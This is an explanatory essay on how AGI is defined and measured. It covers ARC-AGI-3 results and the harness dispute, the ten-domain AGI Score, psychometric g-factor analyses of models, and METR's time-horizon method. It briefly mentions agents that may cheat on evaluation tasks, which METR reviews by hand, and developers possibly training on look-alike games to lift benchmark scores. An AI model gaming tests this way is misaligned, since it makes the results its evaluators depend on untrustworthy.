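The best score when ARC-AGI-3 was released in March was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April. Models stayed near that level for some months. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, then 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, at the only setting there was time to test. GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two different results for it.

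| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's memory settings | 99.9% |

With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even once it could finish the games. It observed that the best models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people.

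Astra's notes from play give some idea of how it did this. In one game it used its own compact code for the positions and lengths of the movable parts, and planned its moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", based on rules it had worked out during the game. Astra learned dozens of private games from scratch. That is hard to reconcile fully with the argument by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models excel on familiar tests and fail when the situation changes slightly.

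However, Astra may have had a lot of practice at similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but its developer can still train it on thousands of games like them. ARC Prize warned of this in March and promised to discount such gains as far as possible, which is difficult for a tester who can reach the model only through the company's servers. The same question had already come up with Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible reason for Opus 5's jump in performance, which Anthropic had not explained.

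This matters more for Chollet's definition than for a definition based on results. ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs in a new game, but not how much experience or training the player had beforehand. A person comes to the test with decades of life, and Astra with the largest training run in OpenAI's history, on more than 100,000 graphics chips, as Fried reports. The score is not adjusted for that training, even if it included a million practice games. The result therefore shows that Astra learns efficiently within a game, but not how efficiently it acquired that ability.

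The score doesn't include computing cost either. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game for 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. This objection is weaker because the price of running a model tends to fall quickly.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A day later, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), from the Brazilian technology site TecStudio, said that it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that users were complaining of faults. The score would be a gain of only a tenth of a point if it was achieved with OpenAI's memory settings, but a large advance if it was achieved on the standard harness.

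### Whether the harness's memory belongs to the system

Astra's two scores differ because of what the model can retain between moves. Before each move, a model of this kind produces private reasoning, often much longer than its reply. OpenAI found in July that the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

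OpenAI changed two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. With both turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter gave Astra the same two features in September. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write.

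| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. It makes a large difference to Astra's score on the standard harness but almost none with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat Astra on the standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

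The main argument for counting this memory as part of the system is that people have it too. The testers in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, and nobody would measure a person's intelligence by erasing that memory after every turn. OpenAI adds that it trains and sells its models with their reasoning retained, so the standard harness tested a product that nobody uses. The two settings also contain no information about the games, a point Chollet accepted when OpenAI raised it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

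ARC Prize still has reasons to keep the standard harness. Every company's model gets the same minimal interface, which makes the scores comparable. The interface supplies everything needed to solve the games, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The testers also cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so they cannot check what the model carries from one move to the next.

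A more general worry is that a harness can contain its builders' intelligence. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a result is better evidence of which games suit the builders' strategy than of the model's ability. The adapter is different because it raised Astra's score across a whole set of private games without containing any strategy for them.

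The 99.9% is therefore the fairer measure of whether Astra can learn such games, while the 62.7% is better for comparing it with its rivals. Neither harness changes the model's parameters, so Astra doesn't permanently learn anything it works out in a game.

TNW's headline nevertheless overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings in July and scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, so most of the gain from there to 99.9% must come from the newer model. TNW's criticism does apply to the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which its own launch coverage repeated. OpenAI's launch announcement put those two scores in one row of a table and mentioned the change of harness in a footnote. On the same standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

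*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public games with their general-purpose harness, against 30.16% in the official test. If that result held on the private games, harnesses would deserve more of the credit, because an older model would already have had most of the ability the games require, and poor handling of its memory would have hidden this. But the figure is the makers' own, and high scores on the public games mean little because ARC Prize itself released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

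### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman cited the ARC-AGI-3 result when he promoted Astra, and announced that the benchmark was "now saturated". At the launch briefing he said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, but according to Fried he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Earlier in the year he had put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. He then expected a system whose abilities would still be uneven but which could manage almost any intellectual task that people do with a computer. That is the closest he came to defining AGI, and a perfect score on small puzzle games would not show that a system meets that definition.

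Huang's "AGI has arrived" is harder to interpret, because he had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman, months before Astra, that AGI had been achieved. He meant then that an AI agent could create an app that is briefly popular, is worth a billion dollars and then fades. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. If he still meant the same thing in September, Astra's release did not make the statement true.

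AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by an organisation that promotes research on AGI, notes that neither man's September statement included a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", but according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company's launch materials did not formally claim to have met that definition. Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested in the same conversation that it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

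### Why ARC Prize and others disagreed

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it released the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition of AGI requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, and the games test only one type of learning. Each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of possible moves, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who contradict one another, and the goal may change within days.

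This is a sound reason to withhold the label, but ARC Prize's plans for later benchmarks are more debatable. It is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether an AI can improve itself. Few people could pass a demanding version of either, so such tests might measure progress beyond human intelligence rather than the remaining distance to it. Chen and colleagues' complaint about rising standards would then be partly justified.

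Computer scientist Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", one of many parts of general intelligence. He doubts that a single test for AGI will ever exist. He also predicted that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, which anyone with access to Astra can check. Even one confirmed case would count against Astra under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers every human skill. It would matter less to people who expect AGI to have uneven abilities, as Brockman does.

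Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation and governance of AI at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions of AGI. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and leaves out care and ethical judgement. Its phrase "smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. She concludes from the public evidence that Astra has not reached AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That premise better supports the more cautious conclusion that nobody can say whether Astra has reached AGI.

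According to ARC Prize, the adapter for ARC-AGI-3 changes what the model remembers and adds no advice about how to play. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization", but for ARC-AGI-3 this objection is based on a misunderstanding of the adapter.

### The older tests

The AGI Society compared what Astra had demonstrated by 10 September with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found evidence on several abilities that might make up general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. For two of the best-known tests, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the review lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

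Some of the other proposals in the review require a body. Wozniak's coffee test takes place in a stranger's kitchen, and in the Robot Student Test a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree as the other students do. Astra operates computers, so it could attempt neither without a robot to control. That counts against it only if general intelligence includes physical skill. Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs that people are paid for, is closer to Brockman's idea of general intelligence and the one in OpenAI's charter. The review also includes the ten tasks from Marcus's bet with Brundage, which Marcus referred to in his reply to Huang.

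The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, is the proposal most like ARC-AGI-3. It measures how well an agent adapts to interactive environments that a program generates. Because people do not hand-pick the environments, the test could help show whether Astra's ability extends beyond games that human testers found solvable.

According to the review, Astra also should not be credited with the work of other models. A few days after Brockman's statement, OpenAI announced a proposed proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of a famous open problem in mathematics. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer can check. A company's systems may together meet most of the requirements in a definition of AGI even if no single system does.

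## Scoring AI against a theory of human mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI*, a paper from October 2025, sets a broader standard than ARC-AGI-3, whose games don't test abilities such as telling two notes apart or remembering a name until the next day. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, including Gary Marcus, test whether an AI can match a well-educated adult across a wide range of mental abilities. They give each system an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%.

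### Ten domains with ten points each

The framework rests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. For more than a century, researchers have given people large sets of mental tests and recorded which scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory arranges their findings in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as recalling a list of words. The middle layer groups these into broad abilities, such as working memory, and the top layer is a single general factor. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this scheme to some extent.

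Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from the middle layer, gave each of them 10 points and wrote tasks for the narrow abilities underneath.

| Domain | Examples of what a system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Earn top marks in US Advanced Placement exams; know what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Proofread a document of several pages; write a good essay | 6 | 10 |
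| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern; work out what another person knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order; answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number or a story days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
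| Visual processing | Caption a photograph; rotate a shape mentally; generate a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, copy, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain has its own rules for awarding points. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn up to 2 points for deduction, 4 for discovering rules, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. The rule-discovery test uses Raven's matrices, which are patterns of shapes with a piece missing. The system takes the test once in words and once in pictures. Each time, scoring below the average person earns nothing, scoring above earns 1 point, and reaching the top tenth earns 2. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points.

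GPT-5 also did not earn the point for adaptation. That test is a card game in which the player has to work out the sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as related to ARC-AGI-3. The ability behind Astra's most celebrated result is therefore worth about one point in a hundred here, which would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 58%.

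At least 12 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from sight and hearing: 6 for auditory processing, 4 for visual processing and 2 for working memory that involves images. The original GPT-4 could not handle images or sound in these tests. Much of the rise therefore reflects new kinds of input, though the 7 points gained in reasoning and the 6 in mathematics do not.

Hendrycks and colleagues give no total score for any person, so 57% can't be read as a little over half of what an educated person can do. Full marks require competition mathematics, multivariable calculus and making a short video of a bear catching a fish, among other things. The researchers acknowledge that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in every domain, and that a college degree would not be enough. Most graduates would also score below 100%, but nobody knows how far below.

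The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed list of questions, so anyone can choose suitable questions and grade a system. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but two graders can arrive at different totals. In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published total for Astra or any other newer model. The 57% describes a system from 2025, and high scores on a few other benchmarks cannot replace a new grading of all ten domains.

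### Why the models scored zero for storing memories

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. To earn points for storage, a system must recall something in a new session, with internet search and other external tools turned off. It might read a 3,000-word story or learn the names of several cartoon aliens, go through 48 hours' worth of other experiences and then answer questions. Another task tests whether it still uses the Oxford comma a week after a user asked for it. Linking things earns up to 4 points, remembering the gist up to 3 and exact recall up to 3.

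The score is zero because the models' weights do not change during use. When a new session starts without the old text, a model that was given the aliens' names is in the same state as one that never saw them. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 because better reasoning cannot recover a name that was never stored.

Companies could keep adjusting the parameters after release, but training on new material can damage what a network has already learned, and a model trained on everyone's conversations might reveal one user's secrets to another. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a separate memory module that would change continually as the system gained experience. One candidate is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that training can adjust while the original ones stay fixed.

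In *'It's missing something'* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the newly released GPT-5 a significant step towards AGI but says it lacks "many things quite important", such as the ability to "continuously learn" after launch.

For now, developers work around the missing memory in two ways. They can put everything relevant into the model's context, such as all the code of a large program, using working memory in place of long-term memory. Or they can store documents in a database and have software search it and pass the relevant passages to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". Long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and do not scale to tasks that build on weeks of experience. Searching a database also helps with the model's unreliable recall of facts from training. GPT-5 got none of the 4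 points for avoiding invented facts, which require an error rate below 5% on a set of short factual questions.

Whether these workarounds should count as memory is a version of the dispute over Astra's harness. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write. People rely on notebooks, and a system that looks up a phone number correctly has done what its user wanted. But a notebook works for people because they also remember what they have not written down. Notes are a good replacement for stored facts but not for skills. Someone who woke each morning with no memory of the job could look up a client's address but would struggle with anything that takes practice, such as spotting which of a supplier's figures look wrong.

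The two settings that raised the scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 improved memory only within a task. Software could pass the summary from compaction to a new session, which might be enough to recall the gist of a story, but a phone number would be lost unless the summary included it. Neither setting makes the model itself learn from experience.

People disagree about how much this deficit will delay AGI. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the framework puts AI about halfway to AGI and that ordinary research and engineering will cover most of the rest. Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident. A system with full marks everywhere else and nothing for storage would score 90%, so his forecast requires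 at least half of the storage points. By contrast, the blog post *Continual Learning* argues from the same zero score that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive while this ability is missing. The disagreement is about whether continual learning needs a new idea. The halfway figure cannot settle that, because it counts all points equally, whether they need a new idea or only more training.

### What an average can hide

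Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system that scores 90% in every domain has the same total as one that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. If the tenth domain is memory storage, the second system, unlike the first, can't remember its user from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar example and recommend publishing all ten scores beside the total.

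The total also depends on how the domains are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues gave them equal weights because nobody knows how much each ability matters in an AI, so quick reactions count as much as the ability to learn. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts success on many other mental tests, but that may not be true of machines. Other defensible weights would change GPT-5's total of 57%. Leaving out memory storage would raise it to 63%, while giving memory storage 30 points and dividing the other 70 equally among the remaining domains would lower it to 44%.

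Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, so a measure should penalise unevenness. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

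These averages drastically change GPT-5's overall score. The table below shows the results for its published scores and for a hypothetical GPT-5 that earns 3 of the 10 points for memory storage but is otherwise the same.

| Method | GPT-5 as scored | With 3 points for storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 54% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 49% |
| Lowest domain | 0% | 30% |

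A modest memory would add three points to the ordinary average but 54 to the geometric mean. The stricter methods show where improvement matters most, but they also hide progress. They score both GPT-4 and GPT-5 at zero, although GPT-5 is clearly more capable.

Fourati looks for a compromise by averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. The compromise has a technical weakness. To keep a single zero from wiping out the result, he replaces it with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing it with one billionth would halve that to about 8%, since the tenth root of a thousand is roughly two. Part of his 24% therefore reflects an arbitrary choice. (He also works from an ordinary average of 58% for GPT-5, where the current paper has 57%.)

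Fourati defends his measure by pointing out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% in two versions. This is weak evidence because the puzzles require no memory of earlier sessions, so a missing long-term memory cannot explain the low results. The similarity of the numbers may be a coincidence.

Whether the weakest domain should set the score depends on what the score is for. People who can no longer form new memories after brain damage may still reason and converse well, and few people would say they have no intelligence, but most could not hold an ordinary job. A zero for memory storage comes close to ruling out AGI if the term means a system that can take over a person's work for months, but it matters much less if the term means a system that thinks as well as a person for an hour.

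### The g factor in people and in models

The top layer of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory gives "general intelligence" a different meaning. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called *g*, lies behind this pattern. Psychologists can extract such a factor from test scores as follows:

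1. They give many people the same set of varied tests and put all the scores on a common scale.
2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, a number from −1 to 1. In people, nearly all these numbers are positive.
3. They look for the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call it the first principal component.
4. They calculate how much of all the variation in the scores this one total captures. In people, it is typically 40% to 60%.

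Suppose there are ten tests, and every pair has a correlation of 0.4. The first component then accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.4) ÷ 10, or 46%, of the variance in scores. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 10%.

The pattern is well established. Different sets of tests produce nearly the same ranking of people, and *g* predicts school results and job performance. The cause of the pattern is much less clear. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. But a general factor could also appear if every test drew on several of the same small abilities, or if abilities helped one another to grow during childhood. In either case, *g* would summarise a person's abilities without being something in the brain that produces them.

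Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, applied the method to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. He collected the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although 58% of the possible scores were missing. He had enough data to compare every pair among eight of the benchmarks, and all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor captured 90% of the variation among these models, far more than it does in people. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 591 models, in which a single factor captured 66%.

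Much of the 90% arises because later models are better at nearly everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each score the score expected for the model's release date. The general factor still captured 77%, so models that beat the expectation for their date in one area tend to beat it in others.

The "fall" in his title is a decline over time. The factor captured 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to companies all following the same approach at first, with larger networks and more data, and then beginning to specialise. The share later dropped to 64% on a smaller set of four benchmarks, but that figure comes from only four models, too few for a statistical test.

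Higher scores may explain some of this fall. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink, which weakens the correlations. Krakauer notes that a benchmark becomes useless for this analysis once the leading models are near its ceiling. With seven models in each group, it is hard to separate this effect from real specialisation.

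His claim that abilities now trade off, with progress in one area holding back another, is also doubtful. He bases it on the correlations between the five benchmarks after he removes the general factor, when 7 of the 10 become negative and the average is −0.24. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. A model that is then above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on at least one other. If the five remainders varied equally, this arithmetic alone would produce an average correlation of −0.25. The pairs that remain positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

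Krakauer concludes that AI models have general intelligence in the strict psychometric sense. This is a narrow sense, because a general factor describes how the members of a group differ, not what any of them can do. Pocket calculators ranging from faulty to excellent would show a strong general factor on tests of addition, subtraction and division, though none is generally intelligent. The method also cannot show that a whole group lacks an ability. If every model scores zero for memory storage, there are no differences to correlate, and the general factor looks just as strong. Ilić and Gignac prefer to say that their factor measures achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training, and they found little evidence that the models can reason about new problems.

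### Whether there is anything general to measure

Some researchers think the search for general intelligence is a mistake from the start. Gopnik, who denies that it exists in people or machines, told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Her reason is that abilities can conflict, which is compatible with the positive correlations between people's scores on different tests. A healthy, well-taught person may do better than average on every test even if learning flexibly makes everyone worse at planning. Her argument counts against a single ability that solves every kind of problem, but not against the ten-domain definition, which requires only an adult's level in each domain, whether or not one ability produces them all.

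The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan told the magazine that intelligence tests capture the values and conditions of a particular culture, a problem that affects the ten domains more directly. Schoolchildren today can pass calculus, which people a few centuries ago could not, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than their ancestors. The AGI Score gives 2 points for calculus and others for US school exams, current affairs and popular music. A brilliant scholar from 1600 would miss all of these points because they had never been taught the material. Such points measure what a system knows about the modern world, which is useful in an office but is weak evidence of how well it could learn.

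Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, shares the view of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even human intelligence is not general. Hassabis's answer, that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, is compatible with this, because LeCun is talking about what a limited brain can do and Hassabis about what the same design could do without those limits. But Hassabis's definition would also count a laptop with unlimited memory and time as general, since the laptop could run a program that tries every possible method in turn. People are impressive because they learn so much within a short life, and a definition that removes the limits doesn't measure that.

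Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. In their view, talk of intelligence relies on two unnecessary assumptions: that a fixed set of tasks represents it, and that a hidden quality inside the system explains success. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. Another tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence", but no single version of it can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three games. The third works to improve performance across all three and succeeds. The story shows that an engineer can pursue breadth without a theory of intelligence, but it does not show that no common ability exists, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the demands conflict.

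Their measure begins with a curve, ψ(h), which gives a system's rate of success on tasks of difficulty h. They then calculate the spread of this curve:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality Γ = 1/S

Here h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. The integral adds up the squared distances from that average, weighted by the success rate. A system that fails on some easy tasks and solves some hard ones has a larger spread than a system of the same ability that solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond, so it counts as less general.

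One hypothetical system solves every task up to difficulty 4, and another solves half of the tasks at every level up to difficulty 8. Their curves enclose the same area, so they are equally capable. The spread is 2.3 for the first system and 4.6 for the second, which makes the first twice as general. A user can predict that the first system will fail above difficulty 4, but the second may fail at any level, and a total score would not show this difference.

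The formula is misleading for comparing systems that differ in ability. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has a generality (Γ) of 1.2, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of 0.11, even though the second system can do everything the first can and much more. A system that solves nothing has no spread, which would make it infinitely general. Γ is useful only alongside a measure of total ability, or for comparing systems of similar ability.

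The measure also needs a scale of difficulty, which Dhar and colleagues tie to the resources needed to solve a task, but people and machines need very different resources. Scientific American cites Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Remembering a phone number until the next day is trivial for most people and impossible for a frozen model without notes, while GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics that most adults cannot do. GPT-5 would look erratic on a scale based on human effort, just as people would on a scale based on what is hard for machines.

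## Doing a skilled person's work at a computer

An economic definition of AGI depends only on whether a system can do the work that people do for a living, so it needs no theory of mental abilities. OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This excludes a system that needs a person to direct and correct it at every stage, or one that only matches the people it is compared with. Economically valuable work includes nursing, plumbing and selling as well as programming, since people pay for all of them.

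The charter doesn't give a date for the list of valuable work, and the list changes as machines improve. Companies once employed many clerks to add up columns of figures, until machines made that work so cheap that hardly anyone could earn a living from it. If AI does the same to translation or programming, the work that stays valuable will increasingly be the work AI does badly, and a system could improve a great deal without ever reaching "most". Keeping to the jobs of 2018 would avoid this problem.

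Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, uses a narrower criterion in a November 2026 essay for his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This leaves out physical work and dealing with other people. Mollick points out that it also leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. He concludes that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI by this criterion.

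### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Mollick had access to the model before its launch. He gave it large assignments with short instructions and judged the results himself.

In the clearest success, he asked the model to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for doing this. The model analyzed the keyboard's software to find out how to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, and everything worked on the first try.

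Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the governments invite bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of his MBA students had produced it. The model estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%.

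Mollick stopped before the business opened because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them nothing good in return. The trial therefore tested only the planning of a business. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an earlier experiment at Anthropic in which an AI ran a small shop. The AI sometimes made up the address for payments, so it couldn't receive the money, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Fable 5.2 is a newer model and might avoid such mistakes, but we can't tell from a business plan whether it would.

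For another assignment, the model rebuilt a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on each of the 35 major works on his list. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and neither he nor other AI models found any major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also explained the rhythm of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It didn't notice any of these problems itself, but fixed each one within minutes once Mollick complained.

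In the last of the large trials, the model did original research. It chose to study whether cheaper registration leads to more real businesses, and found suitable data. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little business. Mollick considers the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but not publishable. It is 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. The model also failed to register its methods publicly in advance, although Mollick had asked it to. No person has fully checked the results.

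Mollick calls the overall result "Jagged AGI". Morris, Dan Altman (of Google DeepMind) and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if it matches experts on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. Mollick had used the phrase in April 2025 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. He described them as superhuman at some things but so unreliable at others that people often needed expertise to know where to trust them. By November 2026, Mollick no longer considered simple errors and invented facts the main problem. He thought Fable 5.2 lacked taste, restraint and the ability to see that its own work was poor.

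These weaknesses are harder to test because there is no answer key for judging whether a website is dull. Mollick cannot always tell whether the model lacked taste or he failed to explain what he wanted. His trials show what the model can do with an attentive user, but a few assignments, chosen and judged by one person, cannot establish how it would do on "most" tasks. The label is also a poor measure of how far models still have to go, since it covers both o3 and a far more capable model released 19 months later.

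### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has a more systematic measure. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed to describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

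1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program scores the attempts, and people check the ones in which the agent may have cheated.
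3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

A horizon of five hours refers to how long the tasks take a person. The agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

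The curve is a logistic one, which has a simple form when written in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = r^(log₂(t ÷ h))

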